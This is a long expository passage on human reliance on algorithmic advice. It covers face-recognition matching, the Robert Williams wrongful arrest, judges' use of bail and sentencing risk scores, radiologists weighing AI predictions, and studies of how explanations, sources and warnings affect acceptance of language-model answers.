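Only 5 of the 9,806 matches are wrong, about one in 2,000. About half of the "no match" results are impostors, so an officer who examines those will often find one. If she also reviews 400 matches a shift, she will see a wrong one about every fifth shift, after looking closely at nearly 2,000 correct ones. If she misses the impostor, she will probably never hear about it, and her experience will suggest that the software doesn't make mistakes.

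Better software makes wrong matches harder to catch because they become rarer. Carragher and Hancock report that Frontex, the European border agency, requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1 per cent of impostors and reject fewer than 5 per cent of genuine travellers. If software only just met those limits and 1 in 100 travellers was an impostor, about one match in 94,000 would be wrong. An officer who checked 400 matches a shift would see a wrong one about once in 235 shifts, or once a year.

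Careful review can also do harm. Suppose the officer ignores the software's verdicts and judges both genuine travellers and impostors correctly 80 per cent of the time. Among the 9,806 matches, she catches 4 of the 5 impostors but also stops 1,960 genuine travellers. Her review does more good than harm only if letting an impostor through is more than 490 times as harmful as delaying a genuine traveller. She would probably catch fewer impostors than this estimate assumes, because those the software misses are likely to be the ones who most resemble the photograph.

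Officers can avoid most of those delays by calling two faces different only when they are very sure, but they will then miss more impostors. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25 per cent of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatches. When only 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatches, people missed nearly 50 per cent of them. The experiment involved no software, so the rarity of mismatches can cause misses without automation bias.

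Mueller and colleagues then added real recognition software. Participants judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which were mismatches, first without the software's output and again after seeing it. One group saw only "match" or "mismatch", and another saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. The experiment tests how the display affects people's readiness to call two faces a match. It does not test whether people accept wrong outputs, because the software made no errors on these pairs.

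Both groups became better at telling matches from mismatches, by about the same amount. But the group that saw bare verdicts leaned more towards "match", which led to more errors on the mismatched pairs. The lean appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in answers that participants gave before seeing the output for that pair. A third group, which worked without software, leaned towards "match" about as much. The bare verdicts may therefore have added little to the effect of the rarity of mismatches, while the scores seem to have reduced the lean.

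Participants who saw scores also changed their confidence less when a score was close to the threshold, whereas those who saw only verdicts changed it equally for clear and borderline pairs. Like Carragher and Hancock before them, Mueller and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from adding scores. A border agency might still prefer scores if missing an impostor is its most serious error, but the evidence for them is limited because the two groups took part in consecutive experiments, without random assignment between them, and may have differed in other ways.

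### From a list of candidates to an arrest

Police often use recognition software differently, comparing one image with a whole database to get a list of the most similar faces. A list of eight different people contains at least seven wrong matches, and all eight are wrong if the person in the image is not in the database. An officer who treats such a list like a match at a border will therefore make a serious mistake.

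People are poor at identifying a person from a list of candidates chosen by software. Carragher and Hancock describe a test by White, Dunn and colleagues, who used commercial software to pick eight candidates from a database of millions. Participants identified the right person 45 per cent of the time when that person was on the list. When the right person was absent, they still chose one of the candidates 55 per cent of the time. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work also made errors in more than half of the trials.

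The order of a list can also sway experts. Fingerprint examiners use software that searches a database for possible matches to a crime-scene print and ranks them. Pearson and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that examiners over-rely on this ranking. They wrongly declare more matches among candidates near the top and wrongly dismiss more true matches further down. The rank affects how they read the prints, much as a "match" might affect how Officer Reed reads two faces.

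The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows how a wrong lead can survive a check. Kashmir Hill reported the case that year in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. A man had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the Michigan State Police ran a face search on a still from the security video. The search led to Williams's driving licence photograph. The state police warned in their report that this was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked Williams. Police arrested him at his home and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

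The line-up failed as a check. The contractor had not witnessed the theft, only watched the security video. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in that video, so she was likely to see a resemblance too, whether or not he was the thief. Mueller and colleagues found that people and software partly agree on which faces look alike, and warned that using software to choose the other faces in a line-up could make it unfair.

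A witness's choice from a line-up can be much weaker evidence of guilt when software has picked the suspect for his resemblance to the thief. Suppose a witness picks the real thief 80 per cent of the time. If an innocent suspect doesn't especially resemble the thief, she might pick him 5 per cent of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 80/5 = 16. If software has found an innocent suspect who looks very like the thief, she might pick him 60 per cent of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds by only 80/60, or about 1.3.

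Detectives needed evidence that did not depend on Williams's face, such as where he had been on the day of the theft. Under the city's 2024 settlement with him, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

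## Overriding the machine, and judges who use risk scores

Professionals also reject correct AI outputs, not only accept wrong ones as the detectives in the Williams case did. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation, whether rightly or wrongly. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice that is at least as accurate as the alternative, usually the person's own judgement.

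A single override can't show that someone has this tendency. Suppose the debt software marks a payment date "Satisfied", and an attorney rejects the result because she knows the creditor forged records in another case. What she knows justifies the override, even if this record turns out to be genuine. If she overrides the software on 50 files and is wrong on 40 of them, she is rejecting good advice. But she may have nothing against algorithms in particular, since she might reject a colleague's advice just as often.

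### Seeing too many broken legs

Meehl's example of a professor with a broken leg shows when a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90 per cent chance, or odds of 9 to 1, that the professor will go to the cinema on Friday. A new fact should reverse that prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily passes this test. A headache might be three times as common on Fridays when he stays at home, which would cut the odds of his going to 3 to 1, so the formula's prediction should stand.

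Facts that justify overriding a formula are rare, but almost every case contains a detail that could be mistaken for one. Suppose a formula is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a judge overrides it on 20 of them for reasons unrelated to the outcome. She can expect to correct 2 errors and make 18 right answers wrong, leaving 74 right.

A person who looks for an exception to a formula will usually find one, because a case has many details and the formula uses only a few. A vivid detail can also seem more informative than it is. The person may never learn that the case was not an exception, since a judge who jails a defendant cannot see what the defendant would have done if released.

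### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. Their participants made forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They seem to have forgiven a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

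In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite. They gave participants identical advice on tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their answers further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

The two results are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst's participants became averse to the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's participants had not seen any. Logg's experiments also differed in mostly comparing the algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Expertise also mattered, since national security professionals gave the algorithm's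 advice less weight than lay people did and lost accuracy as a result.

Aversion to a machine is more likely when people are experts, compare it with their own judgement and have seen it fail, and all three are usually true of professionals at work. But it is reasonable to lose some confidence in a system after seeing it make mistakes, as the volunteers did when they followed a poor face-matching system less readily than a good one. The loss of confidence becomes aversion when the person switches to an alternative that makes more errors.

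### How radiologists weighed an AI's predictions

Even professionals who take an AI's advice into account may combine it badly with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray, and in some cases also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each condition, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, often at least two weeks apart so they would not remember its predictions.

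For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction did better than the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.88.

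The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18 per cent, but their answers came no closer on average to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The history was private information in the sense used here, but the specialists also saw it, which may have favoured radiologists who had it.

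The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also improved the judgements of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident that the condition was absent. More information should not make a perfect reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions wrongly.

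To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

Here "own odds" are the odds the radiologist would give without the AI, and "AI evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should change them. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the model that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their reading, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

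To see how the second mistake works, suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7. The AI also estimates 30 per cent, based on the same shadow. Its prediction gives her no new information, so she should stay at 30 per cent.

If she treats the prediction as independent of her own reading, she compares it with the base rate instead. The AI's prediction raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9, which looks like fresh evidence for the condition. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she ends at about 40 per cent. She can even move in the wrong direction. If her own reading had been 60 per cent, the AI's lower figure for the same shadow would normally be a reason to lower her estimate, but the same calculation raises it to 67 per cent.

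According to the fitted model, treating the evidence as independent led radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of assessments, and their error in those assessments rose when they saw the AI's prediction. Their error fell in the quarter of assessments where they adjusted in the right direction but not too far, but losses elsewhere cancelled this gain.

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more might not solve the problem. In the example, if the radiologist gave full weight to both sources, she would go from 30 to 62 per cent, which is further from the right answer than the 40 per cent she reaches by discounting the AI. She first needs to work out what information the AI's estimate adds to what she has already counted. A judge has the same problem when a defendant has a long criminal record and a high risk score. The score is high largely because of the record, so a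 judge who has already allowed for the record should not count it again.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the low weight that radiologists gave the AI with Dietvorst's algorithm aversion, but their experiment doesn't show that the radiologists disliked algorithms. Only 16 per cent of those who answered a final survey thought the AI was inaccurate, and the experiment didn't test whether the radiologists would have given a colleague's opinion more weight. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, so the results are a better guide to how experts combine overlapping evidence than to how they would respond to current systems.

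### Why it is hard to score a judge

The radiologists' answers could be checked against a panel of specialists. Courts have no comparable standard for bail, because a judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

An algorithm can look better than it is when judges act on warning signs that the data do not record. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 (20 per cent) fail to appear in court. She jails the other 40. A researcher might assume that 20 per cent of these, or 8 people, would also have failed to appear. But if the judge jailed them because of unrecorded warning signs, perhaps half of them, or 20 people, would have failed to appear. An algorithm that released all 100 would then produce 32 failures instead of the 20 that the researcher predicted.

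The other obstacle is that judges pursue aims besides prediction, such as punishment and deterrence. A judge may imprison a man for a serious crime even though he is unlikely to reoffend. If a researcher scores the sentence as a forecast, it looks like a mistake, although the judge may have predicted the man's behaviour correctly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, because the researcher has left out something the judge values.

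### The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both problems in their 2018 study of bail. They chose a setting where, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. This reduced the influence of other aims but did not remove it, since a judge might still care whether a defendant would lose his job.

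To deal with selective labels, the researchers relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and remove the 10 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 get into trouble than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom else to jail. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers tried different assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

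In the simulation, the algorithm's ranking could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. The charge is often the most striking fact in the file, so it is easy to mistake for the kind of exceptional fact that justifies overriding a statistical prediction.

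Inconsistency caused some of the judges' errors. A model trained to imitate their decisions did better at reducing crime than they did, presumably because it applied their usual policy consistently. Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

All these gains come from simulations in which a court follows the algorithm's ranking, so they don't show what judges would achieve if they used the ranking as advice.

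### The field trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a randomly selected half of cases.

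Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge agreed with about 70 per cent of the recommendations without seeing them, and with about 75 per cent after seeing them. These figures correct the earlier statement, taken from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that judges followed the recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the trial's counts.

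| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the score recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendations raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. They hardly changed how many people had to pay bail, but they had some effect on who had to pay it.

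Random assignment also gave the researchers a way around the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Nobody knows how many of them would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both groups. If 600 people in the group without the score receive a signature bond and stay out of trouble, compared with 620 in the group with it, then the score must have spared about 20 harmless people from cash bail, whatever the unknown number is. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total in each.

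The lack of a significant difference mentioned earlier held both for unnecessary cash bail and for signature bonds given to people who then missed court or were accused of a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that the judge had become better at overriding the score's mistakes.

The score changed so few decisions that a large improvement was never likely. If it changed 6 in 100 and every change corrected an error, the error rate would fall by only 6 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that this score did little to improve this judge's decisions. It is weaker evidence about other judges and scores, because the same judge decided the cases in both groups and the published analysis used interim data.

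Observational studies suggest a somewhat larger effect on detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues of 22 such studies, which found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent. With that reduction, a court that had been locking up 40 per cent of defendants would lock up about 30 per cent. But the trial deserves more weight, because more than half of the studies in the review had a serious risk of bias. For example, courts often adopt risk tools alongside other reforms.

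### Which judges override well

Average results can hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They used the random assignment of cases to estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most were no more accurate than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

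To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers looked in the case reports for facts that the algorithm did not use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges also looked beyond the score, but they were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, even though this did little to predict misbehaviour before trial.

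The sample contained only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people. That group is large enough to show that useful private information exists, but too small to establish what makes a judge good at using it. A court could not safely copy these judges' habits without first testing those habits on new cases.

These results seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the score alone did worse than the judge. But the two studies examined different algorithms and counted different errors. Angelova and colleagues focused on misconduct by released defendants, whereas the Dane County analysis also counted unnecessary cash bail. The Dane County score recommended cash bail too often, so a judge who corrected for this would appear to override it well.

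Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. An offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures. Black offenders received longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which suggests that judges' discretion reintroduced racial bias.

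Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep offenders out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. This would have served the legislature's main aim of imprisoning fewer low-risk people. The simulation is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score, an assumption that failed in the example of the 100 defendants.

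The departures are also harder to interpret than those in bail cases. A judge may accept the tool's prediction that a young offender is likely to reoffend, but still give him a shorter sentence because she thinks he is less to blame. Her decision counts as an override, but it isn't evidence of algorithm aversion.

### Following a recommendation for protection

A judge can also follow advice without believing that it is accurate. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the algorithm's prediction of risk stayed the same. They must therefore have been responding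 to something other than new information about the defendant.

Albright suggests that judges risk less from a mistake when they follow an official recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, part of the blame can fall on the recommendation. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, partly because judges differed in how often they followed them.

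Elections also affect how readily judges accept advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm was no more accurate before the election, so how often judges follow advice is a poor measure of how much they trust it.

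### The dispute over automation bias among judges

Legal scholars have warned that judges will defer to machines. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025), for example, argues that people who think AI is infallible may rely on it without question, and that this could bias judges and lawyers. It adds that human-like design encourages unquestioning reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi disagree, at least about risk scores, and find no sign of over-reliance in the available evidence. They point out that judges often override the scores, that the Dane County trial found no significant effect on errors, and that the influence of the recommendations in Virginia declined over time.

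These results count against the strongest version of the warning, that judges simply do what the score recommends. In Dane County, the judge still rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations after seeing them. The decline in Virginia also weakens the claim that judges inevitably defer more with practice, although some judges may have done so even as the average fell.

A judge can override risk scores often and still accept wrong recommendations because she trusts the scores too much. Suppose she rejects 30 of 100 recommendations for good reasons, then accepts the other 70 without reading the files. Her override rate is high, but she shows automation bias in most of her cases.

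The score may have misled the judge in some cases even though overall errors didn't change. When the Dane County score recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 8 percentage points more often after seeing the recommendation. Some of these decisions may have been mistakes that the judge would not have made alone, since the score recommended cash bail for too many harmless people. Better decisions in other cases could have offset those mistakes, so the trial can only limit how large the net harm might be.

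Scholars who warn of automation bias have a different gap in their evidence. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* makes an argument about what might happen but doesn't measure judges' decisions. The experiments with doctors and face matchers described earlier show that trained people can accept wrong outputs, so the warning is plausible. They don't show how often judges do so, and unlike those participants, judges have a hearing, opposing lawyers and a duty to give reasons. Risk scores may also sway people less than the warning suggests. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

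Albright's results complicate both positions. They show that recommendations can substantially affect judges, which is hard to reconcile with the view that scores barely matter. But a judge who follows a recommendation to protect herself from blame may still assess the evidence herself. Training her to notice the algorithm's errors would do little if she already notices them and follows the advice anyway.

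The evidence comes mainly from American courts and from simple risk scores, most of which give a judge a few numbers and a recommendation. A language model that drafts reasons for a decision gives the judge much more to accept or reject, so the results for risk scores may not apply to it.

A more direct test would give judges the same written case with randomly assigned risk scores. If judges who saw a wrongly high score jailed the defendant more often, despite clear evidence in the file that the score was too high, the score would have displaced their own weighing of the evidence. Having judges decide once before seeing the score and again afterwards would also separate those whom the score misled from those who would have made the same mistake without it.

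## Explanations, citations and checking

A risk score comes with little explanation, but a language model usually gives reasons for its answer. Suppose the debt software marks a last payment date "Satisfied" and adds that the creditor's records consistently show a payment within the four-year limit. This may reassure the attorney, but it doesn't help her check the date. If the software instead quotes the sentence that gives the date and links to the page, she can check it in a few seconds.

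A persuasive explanation makes a person more likely to accept an output, whether or not it is right, while evidence she can check lets her tell right outputs from wrong ones. In signal detection theory, the first effect is a change in response bias and the second is a gain in sensitivity. The same text can have both effects, since a citation may reassure her even if she never opens it.

### Fok and Weld's argument

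*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI working together to outperform either one alone.

1. To outperform both, the person has to accept the AI's right answers more readily than its wrong ones.
2. If she can't check an answer, she can only trust it blindly, ignore it or solve the problem herself. None of these combines her strengths with the AI's.
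3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is right.
4. An explanation therefore helps only if it makes checking the answer cheaper than solving the problem from scratch.

Finding a path through a maze may take a long search, but if an AI highlights one, a person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, that doesn't prove that no other path exists. Checking legal files often has the same limitation. A quotation can show that a file contains a signed declaration but not that the declaration is missing, so an attorney may have to look through the whole file to confirm a "Not Satisfied" finding.

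The evidence also has to match the question. Fok and Weld suggest that when the task is to find the nearest of three exits, showing the path to one exit would help little, but showing the shortest path to each would help a lot. Similarly, a lawyer who asks a language model for the best precedent can confirm that the case it names is real and relevant, but not that it is the best.

The third step is the most open to dispute, because the AI's explanation can sometimes expose a mistake. If software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld accept this but think such obvious flaws are rare. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it classes a film review as positive because the reviewer praises the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and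 a person who notices this may reject the right answer. Even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

A short calculation shows how cheap the check has to be. Suppose an attorney needs *s* minutes to decide a question from scratch and *c* minutes to check the AI's answer, and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. If she checks every answer and starts from scratch whenever the check fails, she spends an average of

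*c* + (1 − *p*)*s* minutes,

which is less than *s* only if *c* < *ps*. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and a question that takes four minutes, the check must take less than 3.6 minutes. A one-minute check would cut her average time to 1.4 minutes. This assumes that the check always gives the right result. For a prediction such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no such check exists when the judge makes the decision, however well the software explains its score.

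Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these tasks did not let people verify the AI's answers. In 21 of the 24, people working with the AI did not outperform whichever was better alone, people or the AI. In the other three they did, but they also did so without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanations did allow verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The pattern fits the argument well, but five tasks are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

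On this view, an explanation can be useful for a single decision without being faithful, that is, without describing how the AI reached its answer. A list of the thousands of weights in a formula would be faithful but useless to an attorney with four minutes. A quotation that settles the question is useful even if the software reached its answer another way. Faithfulness matters more to a developer looking for faults in the system, or to an auditor checking whether it used a forbidden factor such as race.

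### Explanations and sources in language-model answers

In a 2021 paper, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on two kinds of task: judging whether reviews were positive or negative, and solving logic problems. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. According to Fok and Weld, the explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence did. In the car study described earlier, more detail also raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

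Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with language models, and whether sources have a different effect. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers prepared the answers with real AI products, and the sources were genuine and mostly relevant. The last column of the table shows average accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

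| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants accepted both right and wrong answers more often when the answers came with explanations. When answers came with sources, participants accepted right ones more often and wrong ones less often. When answers came with neither, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so this imbalance is weak evidence about everyday use.

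Sources without an explanation gave the best result here, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If the model had been right 90 per cent of the time, and participants had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as they accepted Theta's, they would have scored about 69 per cent with sources alone and 74 per cent with sources and an explanation. At those rates, sources alone give a higher score only if the model is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. An organisation therefore needs to know how accurate its system is before it removes the explanations.

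Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open the sources, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

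Sources also increased participants' confidence, by about half a point on a seven-point scale when Theta was wrong and by nearly one point when it was right. Many participants evidently took the presence of a source as a sign of quality. If the sources had been irrelevant or invented, participants might have accepted wrong answers more often instead of less.

Participants could also catch errors by noticing contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The explanation about Brazil, for example, gave figures that amounted to about half of South America's population, not two-thirds. Participants accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in three answers, so something else about those questions might explain part of the gap. They were also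 in short texts that anyone could follow, whereas a lawyer might easily miss a contradiction between pages 3 and 40 of a draft.

### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). Studies of AI errors often don't separate the three. A lawyer may doubt a citation but file it anyway because she is short of time. Or she may look up the case and fail to notice that it doesn't support her argument. A warning can make her more sceptical, but it doesn't make the check easier, whereas a link to the right page does.

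In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three changes to the way a language model presents its advice. They recruited 400 people online and gave them two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question, saw advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

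One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the advice. The table shows the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

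| Form of advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. None of the three significantly changed the share of questions that people finally answered correctly. Participants were right 36 per cent of the time at first and 46 per cent after advice. They would have reached 62 per cent if they had chosen the right side in every disagreement.

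The disclaimer did not have the same benefit for the jars. With implied answers, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent, while the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent. This is what one would expect from Fok and Weld's argument, since the change made the advice harder to use without making it easier to check.

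Highlighting low-probability words has a related weakness. A low probability means that the model might have chosen a different word, not that the statement is likely to be false. The model may give "owed" a low probability because "due" would also fit, then give a wrong date a high probability. Participants who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw the plain version did.

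People judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they did so correctly. A court that asks its staff whether they feel able to spot the software's errors could therefore get a misleading answer.

The disclaimer's good result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. It came from two questions, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears on every answer. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as much when the screen warned that it could make mistakes. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they improved error detection on three tasks.

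### The default-judgment trial

Worledge and colleagues designed the Los Angeles debt software to make checking easy. A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scanned images. For each requirement, the software retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out quotations and tables from them. The software looks for each one in the original file and discards any that it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the quotations that remain. The reviewer also sees a short explanation and a link from each quotation to its page. Checking quotations against the file stops the software from presenting invented text as a quotation, but the software can still misread a real one or overlook an important page.

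The trial involved 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with one of the court's attorneys, the students reviewed real debt cases with or without the software. They had up to ten minutes to mark seven requirements in each case. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group with labels that other trained students had agreed on.

With the software, students' accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, at about 94 per cent instead of 88. They also spent 25.9 per cent less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

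| Requirement | Students alone | Software alone | Students with software | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
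| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. For each of these, a reviewer has to search many pages for a particular fact that she can confirm quickly once she knows where it is. Tracing every later owner of a debt takes more reasoning, and proof of agreement is usually in one place. The time savings on those two requirements were smaller and could be due to chance.

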